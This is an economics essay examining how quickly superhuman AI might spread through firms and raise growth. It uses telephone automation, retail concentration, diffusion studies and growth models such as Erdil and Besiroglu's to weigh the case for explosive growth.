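Suppose an activity costs $85 when people do both of its tasks, and mixing people and machines adds $15 in waste. If automation saves $10 per task, automating only the central task raises the cost to $90, while automating both lowers it to $65, so the firm saves money only if it automates both. If automation saves $40 per task, automating the central task alone lowers the cost to $60, even with the waste. A large enough gain therefore makes it worthwhile to start automating before the rest of the firm is ready.

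Superhuman AI might also cause less of this waste. A mechanical switch couldn't talk to callers, but an AI operator could have taken the same spoken requests, looked up the same names and written the same billing tickets, so customers could have kept their telephones and directories. This supports Patel's comparison between adopting AI and hiring staff. But AT&T would still have had to redesign the system to gain more than the operators' wages, and AI that fitted the old system perfectly might even have given the company a reason to delay the redesign.

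AT&T had learned how to convert an exchange by the time it finished Norfolk, so these obstacles do not explain why it took almost sixty more years to convert the rest. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of the delay to the small savings from converting exchanges in small places. By 1940, AT&T and other telephone companies had introduced dial service in 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study, but in only 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of smaller ones. The last manual exchange served an island with about 2,000 residents. Scale would matter less to a firm that rented AI, because an office of five could pay for a twentieth as much computing as an office of a hundred. The firm would still have some fixed costs, such as reorganising its records.

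Weak competition is harder to rule out as a cause, because AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of this time. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this slowed AT&T much, because regulators let it raise prices to cover investments. They also cite evidence that cement plants with more competitors are less likely to install efficient kilns, since each plant sells too little to recover the cost. They add that, under different regulations, Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its telephones, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

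The foreign examples are weak evidence on this point, because state-owned organisations ran the telephones in both countries and faced little competition. Within the United States, a few independent companies adopted Strowger's switches before AT&T did, often in small rural exchanges where it was hard to keep operators on duty all night. That suggests mechanical switching could be useful in small places long before AT&T installed it in most of them. The independents couldn't easily use this advantage to take AT&T's customers, because AT&T refused to connect their networks to its own and bought many of the companies. Superhuman AI would not by itself open a market like that to competition.

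### Shorter delays between countries

These cases come mostly from the United States before 1960, and technologies have spread faster since. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, including railways, telephones and computers. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer ones faster, a trend that began long before the internet. In a 2008 version of the study, Comin and Hobijn found that differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in adoption delays, while differences between countries explained 18%.

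In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. The average adoption delay fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because technologies invented after 2000 have not existed long enough for any country to adopt them 50 years late. But the same trend appears among much older technologies, so it is probably real.

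This gives some support to the view that AI would spread quickly, but it is only indirect evidence about competition. The delay is measured from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, and a technology may count as having arrived once it has a few users. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries were catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they used them. Fink and colleagues see early signs that the gap in use is narrowing for post-2000 technologies. Better communications and trade could also make technologies arrive sooner, even if firms respond no more strongly to large gains.

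### Profit or fear of rivals

Griliches and Mansfield could measure what adopters gained, but not whether firms adopted for that gain or to avoid losing customers. The consultancy McKinsey tried to separate these motives for adopting the AI of the late 2010s, such as image recognition and virtual assistants. It surveyed about 1,600 executives and, separately, more than 3,000 companies in 14 sectors and ten countries. Harvard Business Review's *How competition is driving AI's rapid adoption* reported in 2018 that pressure from competitors had by far the largest influence on decisions to adopt, about ten times that of the profit companies expected from AI.

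The finding has serious limits. Executives may not know why their companies acted, and many companies in a sector may adopt AI simply because it suits their work. McKinsey also advises companies on technology, so it benefits when executives worry about falling behind. The AI it asked about could do only narrow tasks. McKinsey expected about 70% of companies to use at least some AI by 2030, up from 33%, but only about 35% to have fully absorbed it by then.

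Profit and competitive pressure are also hard to separate in principle. If every accountancy firm adopted superhuman AI and cut its fees by the full amount it saved, none would earn more than before. A partner asked about expected profit might truthfully answer that there would be none, but the firm would still have to adopt to match its rivals' fees. In a competitive market, the gain that matters to a firm is therefore how much better off it is adopting than being left behind, which can be large even when profits do not rise. AT&T was able to wait because its customers had almost no alternative provider.

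## Whether a few early adopters can take over a sector

Unlike AT&T's customers, an accountancy firm's clients can leave. If a few of its rivals began using superhuman AI, they might take most of the sector's work even while most firms carried on as before, a possibility Crampton raised in Offsetting Behaviour. Economists use the term market selection for the process in which more productive firms gain customers and less productive ones shrink or close. It happens in many industries, but it has usually taken decades.

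### From lower costs to a bigger share

In a hypothetical town, every accountancy firm spends $950 preparing a small company's accounts and charges $1,000. One firm brings in AI, and its cost drops to $250. It lowers its fee to $800, and clients start to move to it. It still earns $550 on each job, up from $50. It spends the profit on computing power, insurance and advertising, then takes on more clients. The other firms have to pay the same rent and salaries from fewer fees. Some eventually close, and their remaining clients have to find a new accountant.

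The price cut is the least certain step. The firm could instead charge $950, win clients slowly and make $700 a job. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) describes similar behavior among superstar firms, the most productive in each industry. They charge less than their rivals and sell more, but they also tend to have a higher markup (the ratio of price to cost), so customers receive only part of the saving. A lone adopter short of computing power would have even less reason to cut its fee, because it couldn't serve the extra clients. Two or three adopters competing for the same clients would push fees down much further, so a takeover would probably go faster with several early adopters than with one.

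Firms can also grow faster by reinvesting their profits in industries that need less equipment. If a firm earns 20 cents on each dollar of sales and needs 10 cents of new equipment for every extra dollar of annual sales, its profits could pay for it to triple in size within a year. A haulier with the same profit margin that needed $2 of lorries and depots for every extra dollar could grow by only 10%. Investors could lend the haulier more, but manufacturers would still need time to build the extra lorries.

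### How long a takeover would take

Suppose, for illustration, that adopters begin with 5% of a sector's sales and everyone else has 95%, a ratio of 1 to 19. If that ratio grows by a fixed proportion g each year, adopters will have half the market after ln(19) / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Yearly growth in the ratio | Years to reach half the market | Years to reach 80% |
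|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 89 |
| 10% | 31 | 45 |
| 20% | 16 | 24 |
| 50% | 7 | 11 |
| 100% | 4 | 6 |

The adopters' share follows the same S-shaped curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn. This curve gives a more cautious estimate than the earlier example, in which five firms doubled their sales every year and had 80% of the market after four years, because here the last customers are harder to win.

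The starting share matters much less than the speed. If adopters began with 1% of sales instead of 5%, they would need less than two and a half extra years to reach half the market at the fastest rate in the table, and 34 extra years at the slowest.

Even in the fastest takeover, other firms lose little at first. If the ratio of adopters' sales to other firms' sales doubles every year in a market of constant size, adopters have to grow by 90% in the first year, but other firms lose just under 5% of their sales. Many partners would put that down to an ordinary bad year. Other firms then lose 9% in the second year, 15% in the third and 23% in the fourth. A firm that waited for clear evidence in its own accounts might start to reorganise only when adopters already had 30% of the market.

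### How chains took over American retailing

Single-store firms made half of American retail sales in 1977 and a third in 2007, according to *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2018). Large national chains took nearly all the share that the small firms lost. The chains were about 35% more productive, and advances in information technology probably helped them build efficient supply chains. The paper draws on research by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, who found that new stores replaced weaker ones in the 1990s. The sector could therefore improve even if the small shops stayed as they were.

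The change was thorough but slow. The ratio of other retailers' sales to single-store firms' sales doubled in thirty years, growing about 2.3% a year, less than half the slowest rate in the table.

Superhuman AI might give adopters a far bigger productivity advantage than 35%. As a rough extrapolation, if the ratio's growth rises in proportion to the logarithm of the productivity gap, a tenfold advantage would make the ratio grow by about 19% a year. Adopters would then go from 5% of the market to half in about 17 years. With a hundredfold advantage, it would take them about eight years.

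These figures extrapolate from one industry to gaps far larger than the one observed there, so they could be badly wrong. An online accountancy firm could add capacity faster than retail chains did, because it would not have to find sites and build shops. But it might win customers more slowly, because companies change accountants less readily than shoppers try a new store. The extrapolation is most useful as a warning that a tenfold advantage would not guarantee a quick takeover if customers and capacity moved as slowly as they did in retailing.

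### The slow rise of superstar firms

Autor and colleagues looked for the same process across most of the American private sector. They used the Economic Census, a government survey of businesses held every five years, to follow 676 narrowly defined industries, most of them from 1982 to 2012. They measured the share of each industry's sales that went to its four largest firms.

The top four firms' share of sales rose in all six broad sectors studied. The average increase over five years was 2.3 percentage points in retailing, 1.8 in finance, 1.1 in utilities and transport, 1.0 in manufacturing, and 0.8 in both wholesale trade and services. At 0.8 points every five years, the top four would need more than three centuries to gain another 50 points. If the leading firms changed places, as they may have, more sales moved between firms than these figures suggest, but the pattern is still far from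 a rapid takeover.

The study does support the claim that a sector can change while its typical firm does not. Autor and colleagues found that workers' share of national income had fallen mainly because sales and resources moved to firms that pay out a smaller share of their income in wages. Suppose ordinary firms pay workers 70% of the value they add, and superstar firms pay 40%. If the superstars' part of the industry grows from 20% to 50%, the average falls from 64% to 55%, even though no firm has changed the share it pays. Similarly, AI could do most of a sector's work even if a survey found that few of its firms used it much.

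Industries that became more concentrated also had faster growth in productivity and innovation, which suggests that better firms were winning customers. One explanation Autor and colleagues consider is that information technology favours large firms because much of its cost is fixed. Walmart invested heavily in systems for tracking stock and deliveries, which smaller rivals arguably couldn't have afforded. But a firm can rent AI in small amounts, so the first superstar firms of an AI economy might start quite small and have further to grow.

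### Why weaker firms survive

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which suggests that competition doesn't quickly remove the weaker ones. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) reports that in the average American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. The real gap in efficiency may be even larger, because most studies measure output by revenue, and efficient producers tend to charge less.

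Competition still has some effect. Syverson reports that more productive businesses are more likely to survive in nearly every country, period and industry that economists have studied. But weaker businesses get time to recover. A plant's productivity lead or deficit typically shrinks by 20–40% within a year. At that rate, half of it would be gone in one to three years. Errors in the data exaggerate the shrinkage, because a plant that seemed excellent only through an error will seem ordinary the following year. Even so, laggards survive partly because many of them soon catch up. An accountancy firm that fell behind on AI might likewise catch up before its clients left.

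In China and India, the gap between strong and weak plants is more than five to one. Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, used this gap to estimate how much output countries lose when workers and capital stay in the wrong places. Their method assumes that a productive plant should keep expanding, lowering its price as it sells more, until another dollar of inputs would earn no more there than anywhere else. If inputs still earn much more in one plant than in another, something must be stopping the first from growing or keeping the second too large. For example, a firm with political connections may get cheap loans from a state bank while an equally good competitor has to borrow at high rates.

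They applied this to tens of thousands of Indian plants from 1987 to 1994 and more than 100,000 Chinese firms from 1998 to 2005, with American factories as a benchmark. Allocating labour and capital between plants as well as the United States did would have raised manufacturing productivity by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India. Mistakes in company records can look like misallocation, and comparison with the United States removes this problem only if American records are about as inaccurate.

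The Chinese figures also show that faster reallocation is possible. Hsieh and Klenow estimate that moving resources to more productive factories may have added 2% a year to productivity while China was reforming its economy, which is a large gain but well short of explosive growth.

Hsieh and Klenow also mention Brazil, where labour laws raised supermarkets' costs relative to those of informal shops. These shops kept a large share of the market despite being less productive. A rule that burdened AI-run firms more than their rivals, such as a much higher insurance requirement, could protect old accountancy firms in the same way.

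The United States seems to have become worse at moving resources to its best firms. Decker and colleagues studied "responsiveness", or how strongly a business's productivity affects whether it grows and survives. They combined two million annual factory records from 1981 to 2010 with data on output per worker in firms across the private economy since the late 1990s. After 2000, the responsiveness of young high-tech firms was about two thirds of its 1990s peak, and about half in high-tech manufacturing. Productivity differences between firms grew over the same period, so better firms were making less use of a larger advantage.

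Decker and colleagues infer that changing size had become harder or more expensive for firms. They estimate that by 2010 this was reducing productivity growth in high-tech manufacturing by up to two percentage points a year. In the final version, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) more cautiously described the evidence of an effect on overall productivity as "suggestive".

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objects that the years after 2000 include the deep recession of 2008–09, while the earlier period had no comparable recession. The recession may well have made the decline look worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the movement of jobs between firms in the information sector had already fallen sharply by the mid-2000s.

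The finding may apply less to firms that run on AI, because Decker and colleagues mostly measured growth by counting employees. A firm that expanded by renting computing power wouldn't have to recruit anyone, so high hiring and dismissal costs would hardly slow it down. Autor and colleagues also found that the largest firms' share of sales rose faster than their share of employment. But high-tech factories' equipment purchases became less responsive too, so hiring costs were probably only part of the problem. The slowdown gives more reason to expect slow expansion in physical work, where adopters would need buildings and machines.

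### If rivals can rent the same AI

Narayanan's point that rivals could use copies of the same AI is a problem for people who expect slow change. If every firm can rent the AI, an early adopter soon loses its lead, but only because the others have adopted the AI too. If the other firms can't rent it, the early adopter keeps its advantage and takes their customers. In both cases, firms with superhuman AI eventually do most of the sector's work.

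The dilemma leaves out firms that can rent the AI but fail to use it well. Manufacturers in the same industry can generally buy the same machines, yet Syverson's figures show that some produce almost twice as much as others from the same inputs. If AI worked like that, an early adopter would keep its lead for years, and the speed of change would again depend on how fast it could take customers from other firms.

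Customer loyalty would slow early adopters' takeover of a sector such as accounting, because each year they can win only the clients who reconsider their accountant. Loyalty also gives slower firms time to adopt AI, so a sector with loyal clients might change late but with few firms closing.

Licensing rules could limit how much adopters save by using AI, but they wouldn't necessarily protect the firms that don't use it. Suppose the law required a qualified accountant to sign each set of accounts, and one accountant could responsibly sign 500 a year. A firm that wanted 100,000 clients would need 200 accountants. It could afford to hire them from its rivals, which would then be even less able to compete.

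Scarce computing power could slow diffusion whether or not rivals had access to the AI. If chips were so expensive that AI cost an accountancy firm nearly as much as its staff, firms without it would be in no danger. A firm with exclusive access would also struggle to expand.

Competition authorities would matter mainly if one firm had the AI to itself. They could stop it from buying its rivals, or speed up adoption by making it license the AI to them. Otherwise, they might not slow the leader much. Autor and colleagues found that concentration followed similar trends in the United States and Europe, although European authorities acted more aggressively against large firms.

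The dilemma is fairly convincing for desk work if computing power is plentiful. Loyal clients and licensing rules could easily make the change in accountancy take ten years, but it is hard to see what would make it take forty if the savings were as large as the premise implies. The dilemma is much weaker for physical work. Even if AI could control robots, a builder with exclusive access to the AI would need thousands of robots to take over a national market.

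### What early adopters of AI have gained so far

People have predicted for years that early adopters of AI would take over their sectors. In 2018 Axios reported on a McKinsey survey of 3,031 executives in seven Western countries. Among those who said their companies used AI extensively, 71% expected revenue to grow by more than 10%. McKinsey thought these companies could reinvest their gains and build "an insurmountable advantage". But the expectations of confident executives are poor evidence of what AI would do for their companies. Axios also noted that nine companies, including Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, seemed so far ahead in AI research that others had little chance of catching up, but Anthropic, which began three years later, did catch up.

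Sales figures give a better idea of what early AI was worth. *Artificial Intelligence, trade, and firm dynamics* (Gozen, Gunes and Karaca, 2025) compared American firms that employed AI specialists between 2007 and 2018 with firms that did not, matching them by industry, year, size, age, markup and how highly investors valued them. Firms with specialists had 18.6% higher sales on average, and the advantage lasted at least five years. It was smaller for very large firms.

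An advantage of that size wouldn't transform a sector. If adopters with 5% of a market increased their sales by 18.6% relative to everyone else, they would end up with 5.9%. Some of the difference may not be due to AI, because firms that planned to expand anyway may have been more likely to hire specialists. Small firms rarely employed specialists, although they had the most to gain. The adopters used AI for jobs such as prediction and image recognition, and had no AI that could replace an accountant.

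In 2025, participants in an online forum discussed why language models had not produced more dramatic effects. One participant accepted that large organisations would change slowly, but expected start-ups built around AI to show immediate results. Yet they hadn't heard of any start-up that had finished a five- or ten-year project in one year, or of a new software firm taking the market of established firms ten times its size.

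Another participant replied that software companies often have to wait for customers to try a product and report what is wrong with it. A start-up can reorganise itself but can't make its customers work faster. Others suggested that Lemonade was doing something similar in insurance, and that a better product can take years to win because even software firms depend on much besides their software. One expected the big changes to come from new kinds of business. Early television mostly showed plays, and it took time for people to invent programmes that suited the medium.

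The reply about customers' feedback is good, and superhuman AI would only partly solve the problem it raises. The AI could test a program against thousands of simulated users overnight, but a bank would still want to run new accounting software alongside the old system for a few months before relying on it.

A much more impressive case by 2026 was Cursor, a program that uses AI to write and edit code, made by a company founded in 2022. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $2 billion by March 2026 (Çelebi 2026, *Cursor hits $2 billion in annual revenue as run rate doubles*). It had doubled in three months, and 60% of it came from corporate buyers. The investment research company Sacra estimates in *Cursor* that annualised revenue rose from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $4 billion in May 2026.

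Cursor's growth shows that a start-up built around AI can expand far faster than the adopters in any row of the table above, and that large companies will sometimes buy from such a start-up within a few years of its founding. That weakens the argument that corporate customers always move slowly. But programmers can try a new editor in an afternoon and go back to the old one if they dislike it, so this market is unusually easy to enter.

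It is less clear that Cursor displaced other companies. Metavert's *Cursor* treats its growth as a sign that tools built around AI will replace older ones that merely add AI features. But customers may have paid for Cursor on top of the software they already used, and its revenue figures don't measure how much other companies lost. So they don't fully answer the question from 2025 about taking an existing market from much larger firms. A clearer example would be an accountancy firm built around AI whose gains matched its rivals' losses.

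### Whether AI developers would enter the market themselves

Cursor also had to compete with Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI developer Anthropic. In August 2026 SpaceX, which has an AI division, bought Cursor for $60 billion in shares, according to Metavert. An AI developer could likewise enter accountancy by offering its own service or by buying a firm that already had clients.

A developer that competed with accountancy firms renting its AI could use its newest model before they could, and would pay only the cost of computing, without a supplier's profit on top. If it refused to rent the model out at all, it would be in the position of the lone adopter whose rivals can't get the same AI, and it could repeat this in one sector after another.

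But renting AI to everyone brings in money from every sector at once, without the developer needing licences, insurance or client records. Holding a model back makes sense only if no other developer rents out one nearly as good. Companies have also tended to specialise more over time. Autor and colleagues found that the largest firm in an American industry was active in an average of 13 other industries in 1982, but fewer than nine by 2012. They regard Amazon, which dominates several industries, as an exception.

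Superhuman AI could reverse that trend, because the same model could manage an accountancy firm, an insurer and a software company. Developers would then have more reason to enter other sectors, but only while they stayed ahead. If the leading companies kept overtaking one another every month or so, as Patel expects, an accountancy business that relied on an exclusive model would lose its advantage before the end of one tax season. A developer whose AI improved itself faster than its competitors' might stay ahead for long enough, but it would still have to decide whether to use its scarce chips for accounting or for designing the next model.

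## How much growth fast adoption would add up to

Suppose firms built around AI take over accountancy and related office services, which together account for 5% of national spending. If the sector becomes ten times as productive in five years, its productivity grows by about 46% a year, continuously compounded. This at first adds about 2.3 percentage points (5% of 46%) to annual national growth. That would roughly double growth in a rich country, provided the people and equipment the sector no longer needs are put to equally productive use elsewhere.

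The contribution soon shrinks because of the Baumol effect. If the elasticity of substitution between these services and everything else is 0.5, their share of spending falls to 1.6% after five years, and their contribution falls to less than 0.8 percentage points. The country ends up about 7% richer, and would have ended up only 11% richer even if the sector had become infinitely productive.

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by their shares of GDP, as the Stanford economist Phil Trammell explained to Epoch AI. Sectors that became ten times as productive in five years would have to make up 57% of spending to bring growth to 30% a year. At an elasticity of 0.5, their share would fall to 30% by the end of the five years, and growth would fall below 15%. If AI made one small sector after another ten times as productive, each with 5% of spending and each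 taking five years, growth would never rise by more than 2.3 percentage points.

Explosive growth therefore requires either AI that transforms most of the economy within a few years or a feedback loop in which extra output is reinvested to produce even more.

### One large rise in output

The first route produces a level effect, whose size depends on how many tasks AI leaves to people and how badly the economy needs them. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate it with a model in which output depends on the inputs, labour and equipment together, that go into each of a very large number of tasks:

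Y = A × (average of I^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is productivity and I is the input to a task. ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The size of the rise follows in four steps:

1. Before AI, the economy does best by spreading its inputs evenly. If every task gets an amount T, output is A × T.
2. AI then supplies practically unlimited input to all but a fraction f of the tasks. A huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the sum.
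3. The people and equipment that used to do those tasks move to the others, which now get T/f each.
4. Output becomes A × (f × (T/f)^ρ)^(1/ρ), which simplifies to A × T × f^((1 − ρ)/ρ).

Output therefore rises by a factor of f^((1 − ρ)/ρ). If people keep a tenth of the tasks and ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold. If they keep a quarter and ρ is −2, the exponent is −1.5 and output rises eightfold. Both cases require AI that can do much of the economy's physical work.

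Without step 3, the displaced people and equipment would stay idle, and output would rise by a factor of only f^(1/ρ), which is tenfold in the first case and twofold in the second. Jones and Tonetti use this formula, in different notation, to calculate a 19% gain from automating all cognitive labour.

The formula gives the size of the rise but not how long it takes. The average growth rate depends on both:

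| Time the rise takes | Hundredfold rise (f = 0.1, ρ = −1) | Eightfold rise (f = 0.25, ρ = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 58% a year: passes 30% | 23% a year: falls short |
| 20 years | 26% a year: falls short | 11% a year: falls short |
| 50 years | 10% a year: falls short | 4% a year: falls short |

For growth to average at least 30% a year, a hundredfold rise would have to take less than about 17.5 years, and an eightfold rise under 8. For an average of at least 20%, the limits are about 25 years and 11 years.

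Growth might not be steady, though, because automating the last few tasks raises output the most. If the share of tasks left to people falls evenly from 100% to 10% over fifty years, with ρ at −1, growth averages 10% a year but rises from just under 4% in the first year to 39% in the last. Growth exceeds 30% in each of the final two years, so even a change this slow would pass Erdil and Besiroglu's test, which requires only one such year. If the eightfold rise were spread over fifty years in the same way, annual growth would never exceed 10%.

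The final burst of growth depends on firms automating the last tasks as quickly as the first. If firms instead automated the same percentage of the remaining tasks each year, the hundredfold rise would produce steady growth of 10% a year for fifty years.

Trammell gave Epoch AI another reason to expect gains to come late and suddenly. A researcher at OpenAI had to email him an explanation and then discuss it with him on a video call. AI might have written the email faster, but she would have had to learn its wording before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. AI would have saved her nothing until it could also handle the call, at which point it would have saved her all the work.

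### Where the speed of adoption matters

The same formula gives the longest time a rise could take and still average 30% a year:

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% (AI does only remote work) | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 5 years | 9 years |
| 25% | 8 years | 11 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 13 years | 18 years | 29 years |

Hybrid corn took 4–12 years to spread from 10% to 90% of its eventual use, while most innovations take 15–30 years. If people kept 10% of the tasks, AI that spread as fast as hybrid corn would bring explosive growth at almost any elasticity in the table. At the usual speed, whether growth became explosive would depend on the elasticity. Competition between firms could therefore decide the outcome in this case by speeding up adoption.

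If AI could do only remote work, adopting it as fast as farmers adopted hybrid corn would generally be too slow to produce 20% annual growth. Firms throughout the economy would have to reorganise within two to five years, including those whose clients only occasionally reconsider their supplier. If Jones and Tonetti's estimate of a 19% total gain is right, growth would stay below 20% even if all of it came in one year.

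### How well tasks substitute for one another

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution for superhuman AI. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87, which implies a ρ between about −1.2 and −0.14. They take the range from Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke's 2020 review of estimates for the United States. Those estimates are for capital and labour, so they measure how readily firms replace workers with machines when workers become relatively expensive.

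That is only loosely related to how well one task makes up for another, which is what the formula depends on. AI might replace a junior accountant perfectly within the task of preparing tax returns, but no number of prepared returns can make up for a missing partner's signature. The estimates also come from ordinary changes in wages and machine prices, but the formula applies them to an almost unlimited supply of AI labour.

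The results at the top of the range are absurdly large. With a tenth of tasks left to people, output rises 66-fold if σ is 0.45, but nearly 50 million-fold if it is 0.87. These results assume unlimited AI, an assumption that would fail long before output grew that much. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI added only nine times the existing input to every task, output could rise no more than tenfold, even with full automation.

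The lower end is more informative because it doesn't depend on an estimate of σ. Even if tasks couldn't substitute for one another, output would rise by a factor of 1/f, because everyone would move into the remaining tasks. If people kept a tenth of the tasks, output would rise at least tenfold, which averages about 30% a year or more if it takes less than nine years. This minimum assumes that AI is plentiful and that displaced people can learn the remaining work.

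The share of tasks left to people therefore matters at least as much as the elasticity, and the evidence on it is even weaker. Erdil and Besiroglu admit they have no good information about it. They guess that people would insist on a human for 5–10% of today's tasks, much as spectators still watch human chess players although computers play better. They consider 25% pessimistic, but say it might be realistic if AI were so unreliable that people had to supervise it. They accept that explosive growth might well not happen if 25% of tasks were left to people and σ were about a third.

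### AI workers that pay for more AI workers

Even a hundredfold rise eventually ends, but the economy could keep growing by investing in more AI workers. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, investment gradually automates more tasks and pays for more digital workers on each. Over time, doubling the stock of machines and AI comes close to doubling output.

Whether growth also accelerates depends on two numbers in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. The first, d, measures returns to scale. Doubling every input that money can buy multiplies output by 2^d. The second, r, measures returns to research. Doubling research effort eventually multiplies productivity by 2^r. They take r to be about 0.32, from a study of how quickly ideas have become harder to find in the United States, so doubling research effort would eventually make the economy about 25% more productive.

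If r + d is more than 1, doubling all investment more than doubles output. The next round of investment can then be larger still, and growth keeps accelerating. With r at 0.32, d has to be above 0.68. The condition is easiest to understand by comparing three economies, in which labour accounts for 70% of production and capital for 30%, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume:

- **Today.** Only capital is accumulable, so d is 0.3 and the sum is 0.62. Growth doesn't feed on itself.
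- **AI that does desk work.** If desk work makes up half of labour's contribution, d rises to 0.65 and the sum to 0.97, just short of the condition. Given how uncertain the inputs are, that is too close to call.
- **AI that does all work.** If land and natural resources don't limit production, d is 1 and the sum is 1.32, well above the condition.

Meeting the condition means that growth speeds up, but not that it soon reaches 30%.

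Trammell told Epoch AI that models of this kind place no limit on how much research can go on at once. With enough engineers, a factory in such a model could improve by any amount in five minutes, which he thinks can't be right. But he also said that people work together inefficiently because they share knowledge slowly. A few very large AI systems might avoid much of that inefficiency, in which case the models could underestimate the acceleration.

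Trammell also describes economic models in which competition slows innovation. An inventor has to stay ahead of rivals long enough to recover the cost of an invention, so new inventions can't follow one another too quickly. He sees signs of this among AI companies, which spend heavily on each model and then soon lose customers to a better one. Fierce competition could therefore spread existing AI quickly while weakening the incentive to pay for the next improvement. But he thinks a shortage of researchers is closer to being the main constraint.

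Restrepo's model doesn't produce explosive growth, mainly because it takes the growth of computing power as given, while Erdil and Besiroglu let rising output pay for more computing power. They therefore disagree largely about whether chip production could keep accelerating along with the economy that funds it.

Restrepo's growth rates are still very high. The world's computing power rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. His formula would give output growth of about 40% a year if computing power kept growing at that rate, AI did all the work and r was 0.32. But chips were a small part of the economy in those decades, and the rest of the economy paid for them. Once AI produced most of the world's output, the money for its expansion would have to come from its own output.

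### What an AI worker costs

Erdil and Besiroglu's second calculation leaves research out entirely. AI workers simply add to human ones, and a fixed share of output, the savings rate s, goes into building more AI workers and other capital. If each AI worker costs c dollars, growth exceeds 30% a year when

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

At their estimate of $15,000 per worker, the economy would have to save about 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done.

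Their own inputs suggest a higher cost. They assume that a $30,000 chip uses $30,000 of electricity over three years, and they estimate that it could run about 1.6 AI workers for that time. Each worker would therefore cost about $37,500 over the three years, and $15,000 would pay for roughly one year of its work. At $37,500 per worker, the required savings rate in 2023 would have been 38%.

If the price of computing kept halving every two and a half years, the $37,500 cost per worker would have fallen to around $15,000 by late 2026, bringing the required savings rate back to about 20%. However, heavy demand for AI chips may have kept prices higher. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, each worker would still cost about $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced.

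Several other assumptions also affect the result:

- **Depreciation.** The calculation treats wear as negligible. If chips and other capital lost 30% of their value each year, Erdil and Besiroglu find that the required savings rate would double to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached.
- **Robots.** A $100,000 robot for each AI worker would raise the cost to $115,000 and the required savings rate to over 80%. But a robot that worked around the clock could put in as many hours as four people, which would lower the rate to about 31%.
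- **Perfect substitution.** The calculation counts an AI worker as equivalent to a human one. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) objects that this requires an elasticity far above existing estimates for labour and automation. Those estimates come from machines that could do only part of a person's job, so the objection is strong for AI limited to desk work but weak for AI that can do everything.
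- **Delays.** Factories and power stations take time to build. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, an average delay of one year between saving and finished capital would cut growth from 30% to 24%, and a delay of just over three years would cut it to 19%.

Erdil and Besiroglu think they can ignore the delays because their other estimates are so uncertain. But 19% is below both thresholds for explosive growth, so a three-year delay could matter a lot. They note that China's economy has grown by 15% in single years, and argue that AI could help the world build capital twice as fast as that.

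The savings rate could also change. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when the income from machines and AI labour yields enough saving to pay for further automation. The rate might rise if most income went to wealthy owners of AI, who tend to save more of their income, or fall if people spent more now because they expected to be much richer soon.

Land and energy are unlikely to stop explosive growth from starting, but they could end it quickly. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If the economy grew by 30% a year and needed land in proportion to its output, it would fill the rest in 16 years. Sunlight provides about a thousand times as much energy as people use, enough for 26 years of growth at that rate. Better technology could extend both periods.

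Limited demand could also slow growth, because most of the extra output would go to the same number of people. Doubling the number of AI workers doesn't add customers who want food and houses, as doubling the population does. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could slow growth if AI didn't also invent new products, but they reply that in most countries, just giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude.

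### Whether GDP would record the change

Trammell thinks the world could change enormously while measured growth stayed fairly modest. He told Epoch AI that new goods start out expensive and make up little of GDP. Their share rises as they become cheaper and people buy many more of them, then falls once people have as much as they want. GDP therefore consists mostly of goods that the economy is moderately good at making. AI could make one good after another almost free, but measured growth would mainly reflect newer, more complex goods still hard to produce. This Baumol effect would continue even after AI had automated all work.

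Real GDP growth also depends on the order in which goods appear and improve. Trammell imagines a second United States, identical to the real one in 1950 and 2025, except that the iPhone appeared in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Statisticians could record different growth for the two countries even if they measured everything perfectly, because people in each country would have been spending different shares of their income on the same goods when those goods improved.

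Erdil and Besiroglu are less worried about measurement. They cite research that found no consistent bias in rich countries' early GDP estimates. They also cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. But that evidence comes from economies growing by 2% or 3% a year, where the mix of goods changed fairly slowly. Trammell himself doubts that the effect would keep growth as low as it is today indefinitely.

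### The odds that researchers and forecasters give

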